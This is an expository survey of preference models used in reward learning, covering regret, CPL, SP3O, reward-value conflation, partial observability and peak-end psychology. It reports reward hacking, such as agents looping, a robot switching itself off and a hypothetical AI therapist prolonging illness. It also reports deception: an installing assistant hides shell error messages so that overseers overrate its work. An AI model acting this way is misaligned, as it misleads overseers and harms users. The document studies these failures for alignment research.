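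When the successor features are exact, the estimate is never too high, because no policy in the set can outperform an optimal policy, but it can be much too low. If the set contained only the coin-tossing policy, the estimate for cell 4 would be −68. To get a useful set, Knox and colleagues generated random reward functions and found a good policy for each. They also replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favors the largest values, so that the loss would have usable gradients.

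In tests on 100 randomly generated deterministic grid worlds, each preference model generated answers and was then used to learn from them. The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with and without noise in the answers. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 86% of the comparisons. This shows that the approximation works well enough in small worlds when people follow regret exactly.

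### Learning a policy without a reward function

In *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues consider successor features too brittle for environments much more complicated than a grid world. They avoid calculating regret by learning a policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward function or a reinforcement-learning stage.

Their method, CPL, relies on a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its actions random as well as its usual reward. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. In this setting, the best policy and its advantages determine each other:

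$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The better an action is, the more often the best policy takes it. Since regret is the negated sum of advantages, we can replace each advantage with the logarithm of an action's probability. A segment's score becomes

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

and the usual cross-entropy loss then trains $\pi$ itself. Suppose the current policy tosses a coin in every cell of the corridor, and a person prefers the walk from cell 3 to cell 1 over the walk from cell 3 to cell 5. The policy gives both walks the same score, so the predicted probability is 0.5. An update makes steps toward the goal more likely in cells 3 and 2 and steps away from it less likely in cells 3 and 4. Once the policy steps toward the goal 90% of the time in each cell, the prediction rises to 0.99 with $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting.

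The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so a constant cannot be added to every score. This removes the undetermined constant that can reverse the best policy under partial return. Hejna and colleagues prove that, given unlimited answers from a person who follows the regret model with logistic noise, CPL recovers the best policy, in the maximum-entropy sense, for that person's reward. The proof relies on regret being identifiable.

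Hejna and colleagues also prove that with any amount of data, CPL learns a policy that is optimal for some reward function. This guarantee is weak because it holds for every policy, with the logarithms of the policy's own action probabilities as the reward. With few comparisons, many policies fit the answers equally well, and some favor actions that never appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected segment less weight in the loss, which pulls the policy toward recorded actions. They also must assume they know how much the person discounts the future.

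The main experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks. Trained policies that succeeded about half the time each produced 2,500 episodes, from which segments of 64 steps were cut. A program labelled pairs of segments by regret, which it estimated from an agent that had reached 100% success. Some datasets had many segments but only one comparison for every two segments, while others had fewer segments but a label for every pair. Labelling every pair of 2,500 segments takes about three million comparisons.

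The main competitor, P-IQL, fits a reward using the partial-return model and then trains a policy on the recorded data. With the robot's state as input, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when comparisons were sparse, and it did even better when they were dense. With camera images as input, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth when comparisons were dense, but the two were about equal when they were sparse. CPL took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for P-IQL.

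The labels followed the regret model that CPL assumes, so these results show that CPL learns efficiently from regret-based preferences, but not that people's preferences follow this model. P-IQL was not completely mismatched to the labels, because if it fits regret-based preferences perfectly, it learns the optimal advantage function, which leads to the same best policy as the true reward.

Hejna and colleagues also tried CPL on sets of 100 or 500 real human answers about two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops. They first trained a model to predict the answers and used it to label many more pairs. The table compares CPL with P-IQL and with Preference Transformer, which learns its reward with a transformer network. Higher scores are better.

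| Robot and recorded data | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly the best on one dataset and clearly the worst on another. Hejna and colleagues plausibly conjecture that it did badly on the second because a single person had labelled that dataset using rules planned in advance, which may not have matched regret. The methods also differ in much more than their preference models, so we can't tell from the table which model describes people better.

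*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL, citing the computational difficulty of the reinforcement-learning stage and the criticism of partial return as a model of human preferences.

### Judging by the policy in the clip

Assmus and colleagues place their preference model between partial return and regret. They agree that people care about where a segment ends, but they doubt that people know the best policy. Their model, which they built for an algorithm called SP3O, assumes that a person watches the current policy and predicts how well that policy would do if it carried on. The score is

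$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\, \hat{Q}(s_L, a_L)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the person's estimate of the current policy's return from the last state and action onward. The estimate may be wrong by up to a fixed amount $\nu$, in any direction. This is a discounted bootstrapped return in which the forecast concerns a particular policy and has a bounded error.

The choice of policy can greatly change the predictions. Suppose the corridor clips come from the coin-tossing agent and there is no discounting. That agent needs an average of 20 more steps to reach the goal from cell 1 and 80 from cell 5. The walks from cell 3 to these cells therefore score −22 and −82, a gap of 60, compared with 4 under regret. A person who expects the agent to keep wandering should therefore choose between the same two clips far more decisively than a person who expects it to walk straight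 to the goal afterward.

SP3O collects new answers each time it updates the policy it samples from, so the forecasts can reflect the agent's current behavior. It asks for several answers about each pair of segments and converts the share favoring one segment into a difference in scores by inverting the logistic function. If 44 out of 50 answers favor one segment, the estimated difference is about 2. The algorithm uses this number to adjust the policy without fitting a reward function. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with accurate forecasts and segments from the current policy, segment comparisons give the same direction of improvement as the full task would.

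The length of the segments involves a trade-off. If people can watch $N$ steps in total and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

$$\gamma^{L-1}\nu + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln(2/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2 N}}$$

As the segment length $L$ increases, the first term shrinks because the person's forecast starts later and counts for less. The second term grows because there are fewer segments. At $\gamma = 0.99$, going from 5 steps to 50 reduces the weight on the forecast error from 0.96 to 0.61 but roughly triples the second term. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best segment length increased with the viewing budget, which is consistent with the formula.

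On three simulated robots, SP3O with the best of three segment lengths beat three other algorithms that don't use a reward model, at least on the longest tasks. A program supplied all the answers. For $\hat{Q}$, it used the rewards that the agent collected after the segment, which a person would have to guess.

The program also answered 50 times for each pair. With tasks of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, this comes to about 4.5 million answers over the 100 updates of a training run. The 2017 experiments used 700 human answers per robot task. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O is suitable only where feedback is easy to get, and suggest using rules, AI feedback or a learned preference model to reduce the burden on people.

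## What is learned when the model is wrong

Fitting a reward function with the partial-return model produces no visible failure when people judge clips in some other way. The algorithm still finds the per-step numbers whose sums best predict people's preferences. Stage two still trains a policy on those numbers as if they were rewards, so the resulting policy depends on what they actually measure.

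In several experiments, the learned rewards seem to have measured reward that was still to come. This worked well for the Enduro agent of 2017, which outperformed one trained on the true score. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two other Atari games in which Ibarz and colleagues had worse results in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key that completes the level. It received learned reward for being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward but no points, when it should have jumped up and caught him.

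Crediting progress helped in one game and ruined the agent's play in two others. Two lines of work explain how both can happen.

### Advantage used as reward

Suppose people choose by regret, as the 2022 study by Knox and colleagues suggests they roughly do. Their choices then depend on sums of optimal advantages, so a partial-return learner can fit them perfectly by setting $\hat{r} = A^*$. In the corridor, it would learn a reward of 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away (−1 at the wall), although the true reward is −1 for every step.

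Stage two then adds these numbers up over whole episodes. This looks like double counting, since an advantage already takes the future into account. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues prove that it does no harm if the advantages are exact. The reason is the same one that made the discount factor irrelevant for one-step segments. The largest advantage in every state is zero, so the best achievable return is zero from anywhere, and the future adds nothing to an action's value:

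$$\hat{Q}^*(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = \hat{r}(s,a).$$

The best actions under $\hat{r}$ are the ones with the largest immediate reward. If $\hat{r} = A^*$, these are exactly the best actions under the true reward, so the mistake leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

Using the advantage as the reward also makes learning faster. With −1 for every step, an untrained agent in cell 10 gets the same reward in either direction. It can tell the two moves apart only after it has found the goal and worked the consequences back through nine other cells. With rewards of 0 and −2, it needs only to try one step in each direction. The advantage equals the true reward shaped with $\Phi = V^*$, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell singled out in their 1999 work on shaping because it leaves so little for the agent to learn.

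Knox and colleagues tested the use of advantages as rewards in 100 small grid worlds. They fitted advantages to 100,000 error-free preferences per world, all generated by the regret model, and then ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values by trial and error. It learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantages. An agent that knew the advantages and took the action with the highest one in each state, without reinforcement learning, outperformed all the others. Mistaking advantages for rewards therefore adds an unnecessary second stage.

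Marklund and Van Roy extend the result to people who compare an agent's decisions with those of an ordinary policy $\bar{\pi}$ instead of the best one. If the advantages under $\bar{\pi}$ serve as the reward, the value of every policy $\pi$ changes by the same amount:

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{learned}}(s) = V^{\pi}_{\text{true}}(s) - V^{\bar{\pi}}_{\text{true}}(s)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same. In the corridor, with the coin-tossing agent as the standard, walking straight from cell 4 to the goal would collect −4 − (−68) = 64, and tossing coins would collect 0 on average.

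Both results require the person to understand the environment. If the person mistakes the wall behind cell 10 for a door, they see pushing against it as the best move there, so a partial-return learner gives that move a reward of zero. In the real environment, the agent can then push against the wall forever without losing any reward, while its first step back toward the goal has a reward of −2.

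### Estimation error and loops

With finite data, the learner only approximates the advantage, and the approximation's largest value in each state may not be zero. Comparisons between segments of equal length also can't determine a constant added to every value.

Suppose every estimate in the corridor is too high by $c$. A step toward the goal then earns $c$, and a step away earns $-2 + c$. A round trip between two neighbouring cells totals $-2 + 2c$, and one push against the wall totals $-1 + c$. If $c$ is below 1, every loop loses reward and the agent still walks straight to the goal. If $c$ is above 1, every loop gains reward, and the agent can collect unlimited reward by never reaching the goal.

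Advantage estimates that are too low are harmful in tasks that should continue indefinitely. Suppose a robot should patrol a building forever. Each step of its patrol has an advantage of zero, and switching itself off has a negative advantage. If the estimates are 0.1 too low, each patrol step gets a reward of -0.1. Without discounting, the total penalty for patrolling eventually exceeds any one-off penalty for switching off, so the robot maximizes its return by switching itself off.

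Knox and colleagues therefore proposed that what goes wrong depends on the loop with the largest total learned advantage, where a loop is a segment that starts and ends in the same state. If that total is positive, an agent that uses the learned advantage as a reward will avoid ending the episode, and if it is negative, the agent will end the episode when it can. A uniform error doesn't affect an agent that takes the action with the highest learned advantage, because adding the same constant to every action's advantage doesn't change which one is highest.

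They compared the two kinds of agent in 90 grid worlds of three to ten cells. In 30 of these worlds the best policy never ends the episode, and in the other 60 it does. For each world, they varied three settings:

- 10, 100 or 1,000 answers
- segments of one or two steps
- answers with or without noise

The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 of the resulting 1,080 runs. Knox and colleagues report that 73 of the other 75 went as they had predicted. In the remaining two, both agents were close to optimal. By the paper's reasoning, the agent that treats advantages as rewards should do worse if there is a positive loop when it ought to finish, or a negative loop when it ought to continue. The paper's table of predictions has the two agents the other way round, which is probably a misprint.

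A difference in 7% of runs suggests that the mistake is usually harmless, at least in very small worlds where a program generates the preferences based on regret. But Knox and colleagues don't know what determines whether the largest loop total is positive or negative, so a designer can't predict which way an agent will be biased.

One repair is to subtract the largest learned advantage in each state from all the advantages in that state, so that the maximum is zero. In the 90 grid worlds, this removed every difference between the two agents. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because it is safe only if people choose by regret. If they choose by partial return, the learner finds the true reward of −1 for every step of the corridor, but the subtraction changes each −1 to 0, which leaves the agent no incentive to move.

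Their preferred remedy is to include segments that run past the end of an episode, as they had done with their delivery data. In 30 grid worlds, including such segments moved the largest learned advantages closer to zero, though not all the way. This greatly improved the agents that used the advantages as rewards and made no noticeable difference to those that just chose the action with the highest advantage.

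### Value used as reward

A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues use this example to separate terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else. An assistant that mistakes an instrumental goal for a terminal one will cook more vegetables for someone who would have been happier with a healthier ice cream.

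The paper's main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The task never ends, and a policy's score is its average reward per step.

- In the common state, the reward is 0. Moving succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise the agent remains where it is.
- In the instrumental state, the reward is −1. Moving always leads to the terminal goal, and staying keeps the agent in place.
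- At the terminal goal, the reward is a large number $M$, and the agent then returns to the common state.

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the others. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stops in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible.

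The instrumental state has a negative reward but a high value. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the terminal goal has a value of 19.81, which is its reward of 20 minus the average reward per step of 0.19. The instrumental state has a value of $-1 - 0.19 + 19.81 = 18.63$.

Now suppose a person compares single transitions by bootstrapped return, with accurate expectations. Both transitions start in the same state, so the reward there cancels and only the value of the state reached matters. The partial-return learner in the paper gives each state one reward and includes the reward of the state reached in its sum. It can match the person's choices only if the difference between the rewards of two reachable states equals the difference between their values. Marklund and colleagues turn this into a theorem. The learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, provided that

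1. the data are unlimited,
2. each pair compares two transitions from the same state, and
3. a chain of such comparisons connects all the states.

An agent trained on this reward earns 18.63 for each step in the instrumental state. If it moves on, it earns 19.81 once and then spends about 100 steps in the common state earning nothing. So it stays and gets the worst possible true reward, even though the person, given the choice, picks moving on to the goal over staying 77% of the time.

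A further theorem shows that this outcome doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Under the same conditions on the data, the agent ends up with −1 per step for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, provided that

$$M > \frac{1 + \epsilon + \epsilon^2}{1 - \epsilon^2}.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.01$, any $M$ above about 1.01 is enough.

With longer segments, the sums contain more of the true reward, so the learner recovers some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues describe such a mixture by a degree of conflation $\beta$, meaning that, up to a shift and a positive rescaling,

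$$\hat{r} = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V^*.$$

For any minimum value of $\beta$ above zero, the agent provably gets stuck in the instrumental state once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this happens once $\beta$ exceeds about 6%.

The theorems cover only this small environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can seldom revisit high-reward states but can easily linger in promising states with low reward. Montezuma's Revenge fits this description, since completing the level ends the game and the ladder is always available. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. A reward learned from comparisons of session transcripts would probably credit the short abstentions. Since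 a cured patient would stop coming, the AI could then collect the most reward by prompting one short abstention after another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases like these, where the learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value.

### Why advantage is mild and value is severe

The advantage and the value function both contain forecasts of future reward, but the advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent is leaving. In a deterministic task, one step's advantage is $r + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, minus the average reward per step if the task never ends. Around a loop, the values cancel and only the true rewards remain, so the agent gains nothing from a state's high value by returning to it repeatedly. If the value function is used as the reward, the values don't cancel, and the agent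 receives the full forecast at every step it spends in that state.

The table gives the average reward per step in the three-state example, with the value of the common state set to 0.

| Reward the agent receives | Always move | Stop in the instrumental state |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.19 | −1 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −1.19 |
| Value | 0.38 | 18.63 |
| 90% true reward, 10% value | 0.21 | 0.96 |

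The corridor shows the same contrast. Suppose the designer shifts the learned rewards so that they average zero, as Christiano and colleagues did. If the learner has recovered the values of cells 1 to 10, the reward per step is 4.5 in cell 1 and 3.5 in cell 2, so the agent does best to move back and forth between them and never enter the goal. If it has recovered the advantages, the reward is 0.95 for a step toward the goal and −1.05 for a step away. A round trip then totals −0.1, so the agent still goes to the goal, but by a small margin.

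Whether people choose by regret or by bootstrapped return does not by itself determine whether the learned reward is safe. When outcomes are deterministic and both segments start in the same state, the starting value cancels, so a well-informed person makes the same choices under either score. The learner can fit those choices with advantages or with values, and which it finds depends on what the reward is allowed to depend on. In the theorem about value, the reward depends only on the state, so the learner cannot subtract the value of the state the agent leaves. A reward that depends on the whole transition could take either form, and comparisons that all start from the same state wouldn't determine which. That would also require pairs with different starting states, where the two scores make different predictions.

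The choice of pairs can distort the learned reward in another way. Marklund and Van Roy consider two actions available in the same state, with true rewards of 0 and 0.5. Suppose the clip of the worse action ends in a state worth 1, and the clip of the better action ends in a state worth −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so a person picks the worse action with probability 0.82. If the dataset contains enough pairs like this one, a partial-return learner will give the worse action the higher reward, even though the person's expectations are correct. An algorithm that chooses its own queries, as the 2017 one did, therefore affects the reward it learns through that choice.

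### People who see only part of what happened

A reward function can go wrong even if people compare sums exactly as the model assumes. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study people who compare whole trajectories by their total reward but can't observe everything the agent did. The person sees observations $o$, forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about the states behind them, and scores each trajectory by its expected return under that belief:

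$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot \mid o_1)}[G] - \mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot \mid o_2)}[G]\big)\Big)$$

Here $G$ is the true return and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. A standard learner assumes that the person saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited data the learner recovers how good each trajectory looks to the person, up to a constant, and the agent maximizes that instead of $G$.

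In the paper's example, an assistant installs software by running shell commands and can hide error messages by redirecting them where nobody reads them. A log without errors could mean that the assistant left the system alone, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the errors.

For example, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, an untouched system 0 and a failed installation −4. If a person who sees a log with neither an error nor a success message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they value that log at −0.4. At a temperature of 1, the person prefers a hidden failure to a visible one with probability 0.97, although the two are equally bad. Suppose also that installation succeeds only 30% of the time. Trying is then worth $0.3 \times 6 - 0.7 \times 4 = -1$, so the assistant should leave the system alone. Under the learned reward, however, trying and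 hiding any failure is worth $0.3 \times 6 - 0.7 \times 0.4 = 1.52$, while leaving the system alone is worth −0.4, so the trained assistant will try to install and will hide the errors in the 70% of cases where it fails.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent makes people overestimate its return more than they would if it followed the policy that is best under the true reward. They also define overjustification, where the agent gives up some true return so that people won't underestimate it, for instance by producing overly detailed logs. They prove that, when observations are deterministic, a policy that is best under the learned reward but not under the true one must show at least one of these faults.

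The problem would disappear if people knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, because they would then discount a suspiciously clean log by the right amount. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They also examine a learner that knows what people believe and takes it into account. Such a learner can sometimes determine the return of every trajectory up to a constant, but sometimes an ambiguity remains that no amount of data can remove. In the installation example, lowering the return of an untouched system by 1 and raising that of a hidden failure by 9 leaves the expected return of a clean log unchanged, since $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 9 = 0$. The learner therefore can't tell from the choices alone that a hidden failure is bad. It needs a further assumption, such as that a failure is equally bad whether or not anyone sees it.

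### How wrong can the model be?

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the learned reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for demonstrations rather than comparisons. It measures error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the assumed probabilities match the person's real ones and grows as they differ more. It measures error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and learned parameters.

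Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to any task with continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every state, but whose data lead to a reward error of more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. They construct this demonstrator by changing the action probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset, and they think such a person is unlikely to exist.

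Their positive result rules out such sudden changes. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, for both the real person and the model. Roughly, this means that making chocolate more rewarding never makes somebody who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. If the constant $c > 0$ measures the curvature, then on average over datasets

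$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\theta} - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times (\text{average KL divergence in the states the person visits}).$$

Halving the error in the human model halves the bound on the error in the learned reward, so better models of people should lead to more accurate rewards. The assumption behind this bound can fail even in a simple navigation task, but Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it. Small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward in grid worlds and a simulated moon landing, with both simulated biases and real demonstrations.

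This is less reassuring for partial return. The theorem needs curvature in every direction, but a single comparison is unaffected by any change to the reward that preserves the difference between the two sums, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly to comparisons. The error can also be large. Suppose a person chooses by regret between two two-step walks from cell 3, one toward the goal and one away from it. The true probability of choosing the walk toward the goal is 0.98, but the partial-return model predicts 0.5. The divergence is 0.60, out of a maximum of 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5.

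*Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates the effects of larger errors, again with demonstrations. It compares a learner that knows what kind of irrationality a simulated person has with one that always assumes noisy rationality. In random tasks and a driving task, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed learning far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid world heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they look ahead. The learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the two rewards are nearly equal.

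A small error in the learned reward can still lead to bad behaviour. Hong and colleagues bound the distance between reward parameters, but point out that some environments greatly amplify small differences between two rewards. The three-state example is one of them. At a conflation of 7%, the learned reward for the instrumental state is 0.37 instead of −1, and the other two rewards barely change. This error is small on a scale from −1 to 20, but it is enough to change the resulting policy from the best possible to the worst.

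## Whether people add up moments

People may not judge a segment by the sum of its rewards, even if they ignore everything outside it. The partial-return model gives every step the same weight, so a bad moment lowers the total by the same amount wherever it comes and whatever surrounds it. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption about pain and pleasure since the early 1990s, and people's judgements have often violated it.

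Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, illustrate the case for adding up moments with an imagined series of painful daily injections. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted that total suffering is a sum. If suffering is a sum, adding a painful moment can only make an episode worse.

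The rival model is a weighted average whose weights add up to 1 however long the episode lasts. In the version Fredrickson and Kahneman prefer, most moments have zero weight and the judgement depends on a few "snapshots", mainly the most intense moment (the peak) and the last one (the end).

### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students films with almost no plot, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier and one of a surgeon amputating a limb. Twelve of the films came in two versions, one about three times as long as the other, and each student saw one version of each. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment. After each film, they marked their overall pleasure or displeasure on a 100-millimetre line.

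The long unpleasant films lasted 84 seconds on average and the short ones 29, but the average displeasure rating rose only from 55 to 65. Tripling the length of the pleasant films made no reliable difference to their ratings. Students rated the long film of waves on a beach lower than the short one (45 versus 51), although their average feelings had stayed positive to the end.

The table shows how well different measures predicted a student's overall ratings, as correlations averaged over the students.

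| Predictor | Pleasant films | Unpleasant films |
|---|---|---|
| Peak and end together | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Peak alone | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End alone | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Duration | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Duration, holding peak and end constant | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Duration had a small effect on ratings of the unpleasant films because feelings got worse as the films went on. The students had noticed the difference in length, since they estimated that the long versions were about twice as long as the short ones, but it had little influence on their ratings.

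In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students went through two painful trials. In one, they held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the other, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, so anyone who added up the pain would have chosen the shorter one. In a repeat without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

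The preference depended on the milder ending. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell clearly in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split almost evenly.

In a study published in 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe early results from 101 patients, whose procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The worst pain and the pain of the last few minutes predicted the patients' later judgements well, but the length of the procedure did not. Critics objected that most of the patients had been under the influence of anaesthetics.

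*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomized trial of 682 patients that tested whether changing the end of a procedure changes how people remember it. For half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but less painful than the rest of the procedure. These patients rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group, and afterwards rated the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9. The length of the procedure was almost unrelated to how painful patients remembered it being, even among those who had received no anaesthetic.

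Later research supports both findings. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between peak-and-end scores and overall judgements. Duration had essentially no effect.

### When both clips have the same length

Duration neglect hardly affects the usual comparison in reward learning, because the two segments have the same number of steps. The average reward is then the sum divided by a constant, so a person who averages rewards ranks every pair the same way as a person who adds them.

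Alaybek and colleagues found that the plain average predicted judgements about as well as the peak and end did. In the colonoscopy trial, average pain correlated at 0.56 with remembered discomfort, compared with 0.44 for the worst pain and 0.33 for pain in the last three minutes. The average also explains the choice in the cold-water experiment, because adding a milder half-minute lowers it.

Averaging would still cause a problem when segments differ in length. Knox and colleagues used segments that end early to determine the constant that equal-length comparisons cannot determine. But if people average over only the steps the agent takes, a single step into the goal and a two-step walk elsewhere in the corridor both score −1, so comparing them no longer helps determine the constant.

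The effect of order is stronger evidence against the sum. In 1992, Carol Varey and Kahneman asked people to judge how bad someone else's experience had been from a list of discomfort ratings made every five minutes. Ratings of 2, 5, 8 and of 8, 5, 2 have the same length, sum and average, but the average of peak and end is 8 for the first list and 5 for the second. People's judgements were highly sensitive to whether discomfort rose or fell. They also judged 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less bad than 2, 5, 8, although the longer list adds up to 19 and the shorter one to 15. Peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variance in the judgements, and duration for only 3% more.

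This task resembles reward learning more than the cold-water experiment does, because people judged a record of something that happened to another person. In the colonoscopy research, the worst and final moments also influenced doctors' and nurses' judgments of a patient's discomfort, but the duration did not.

However, the format of the record matters. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, point out that nobody in the 1992 study had to remember anything, because all the ratings were on the page. They suspected that people tend to average a list of numbers but judge the total area of a bar chart. They gave 113 students the same task in different formats, and using charts could eliminate the neglect of duration. They conclude that people who don't have to rely on memory will use all the moments, not just the peak and the end.

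None of these experiments tested judgements of events as brief as the 2017 robot clips, or judgements of how well somebody performed a task. The clips lasted 1.5 seconds, while the shortest film in the 1993 study lasted 21 seconds. A robot clip also differs from a list or a chart, and it makes little demand on memory.

The last moment may also matter less in a clip. In an earlier study by Fredrickson, pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. Feelings during the final conversation closely matched judgements of the whole relationship among people who thought the acquaintance was over, but not among those who expected to meet again. Researchers usually cut clips from the middle of an episode, so a rater has little reason to treat the last frame as an ending.

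The effect of the peak is harder to dismiss. The people who compared drives for Nayak and colleagues could give reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". Path length is a sum over steps, but clearance, as most people would understand it, depends on a single moment, the closest approach to an obstacle. Smoothness depends on how each step compares with the one before. The 2017 raters were told to treat any clip in which the agent dies as definitely bad, so one moment could decide their judgment too.

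### A spill at the end

Suppose a robot carries a tray of drinks, and a person compares two four-step clips of it. In one, the tray wobbles throughout. In the other, the tray stays nearly level until the robot spills a drink at the last step.

| Segment | Reward at each step | Sum | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wobble | −3, −3, −3, −3 | −12 | −3 |
| Late spill | 0, −1, −1, −6 | −8 | −6 |

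Under the partial-return model, the person has a 0.98 probability of choosing the clip with the spill. If the person instead judges each clip by the average of its worst and last moments, with the same logistic noise, they have a 0.95 probability of choosing the clip with the wobble.

A partial-return learner can still fit this person's choice. If its other rewards are correct, it must set the spill penalty to 13 instead of 6, so that the sums are −12 and −15 and differ by the required 3. An agent trained on the result will wobble for four steps to avoid a spill, although under the true reward more than two steps of wobbling is worse than the spill.

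If the spill comes at the first step instead, the rewards are −6, −1, −1, 0. The average of worst and last is then −3, the same as for the wobble, and the learner needs a penalty of 10 to reproduce the tie. It can't assign both 13 and 10 to the same event, so the penalty it learns is a compromise. If researchers cut clips at random, a spill will appear at every position about equally often, and the extra weight on the end will act mostly like noise. But a fall that ends the episode always comes last in its clip unless filler follows, so its penalty would be consistently too large.

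Whether a larger penalty is a mistake depends on what the person wants. Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice of the longer cold-water trial as an error. They doubt that the students would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if somebody had offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds. If judgements of the tray are like that, the learner should allow for the peak and end when it interprets the answers, and then train the agent on the plain sum. But a restaurant owner may really think that one spill is worse than a lot of wobbling, in which case the penalty of 6 was wrong. Choices between finished clips can't distinguish this owner from someone making the error, because both give the same answers.

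### Weights and memory in the reward model

Preference Transformer, which Changyeon Kim and colleagues published in 2023, drops both the equal weights and the assumption that a step's reward depends only on that step. Its choice probability is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_t w_t(\sigma_1)\, \hat{r}_t(\sigma_1) - \sum_t w_t(\sigma_2)\, \hat{r}_t(\sigma_2)\right)$$

where $\hat{r}_t$ can depend on everything in the segment up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole segment, including what comes later. One part of the network reads the segment in order and produces the rewards. A second part compares all the steps with one another and produces the weights, which add up to 1. The score is therefore a weighted average of the kind that Fredrickson and Kahneman proposed. It could represent the tray example by putting half the weight on the worst step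 and half on the last, and if these are the same step, that step gets all of it.

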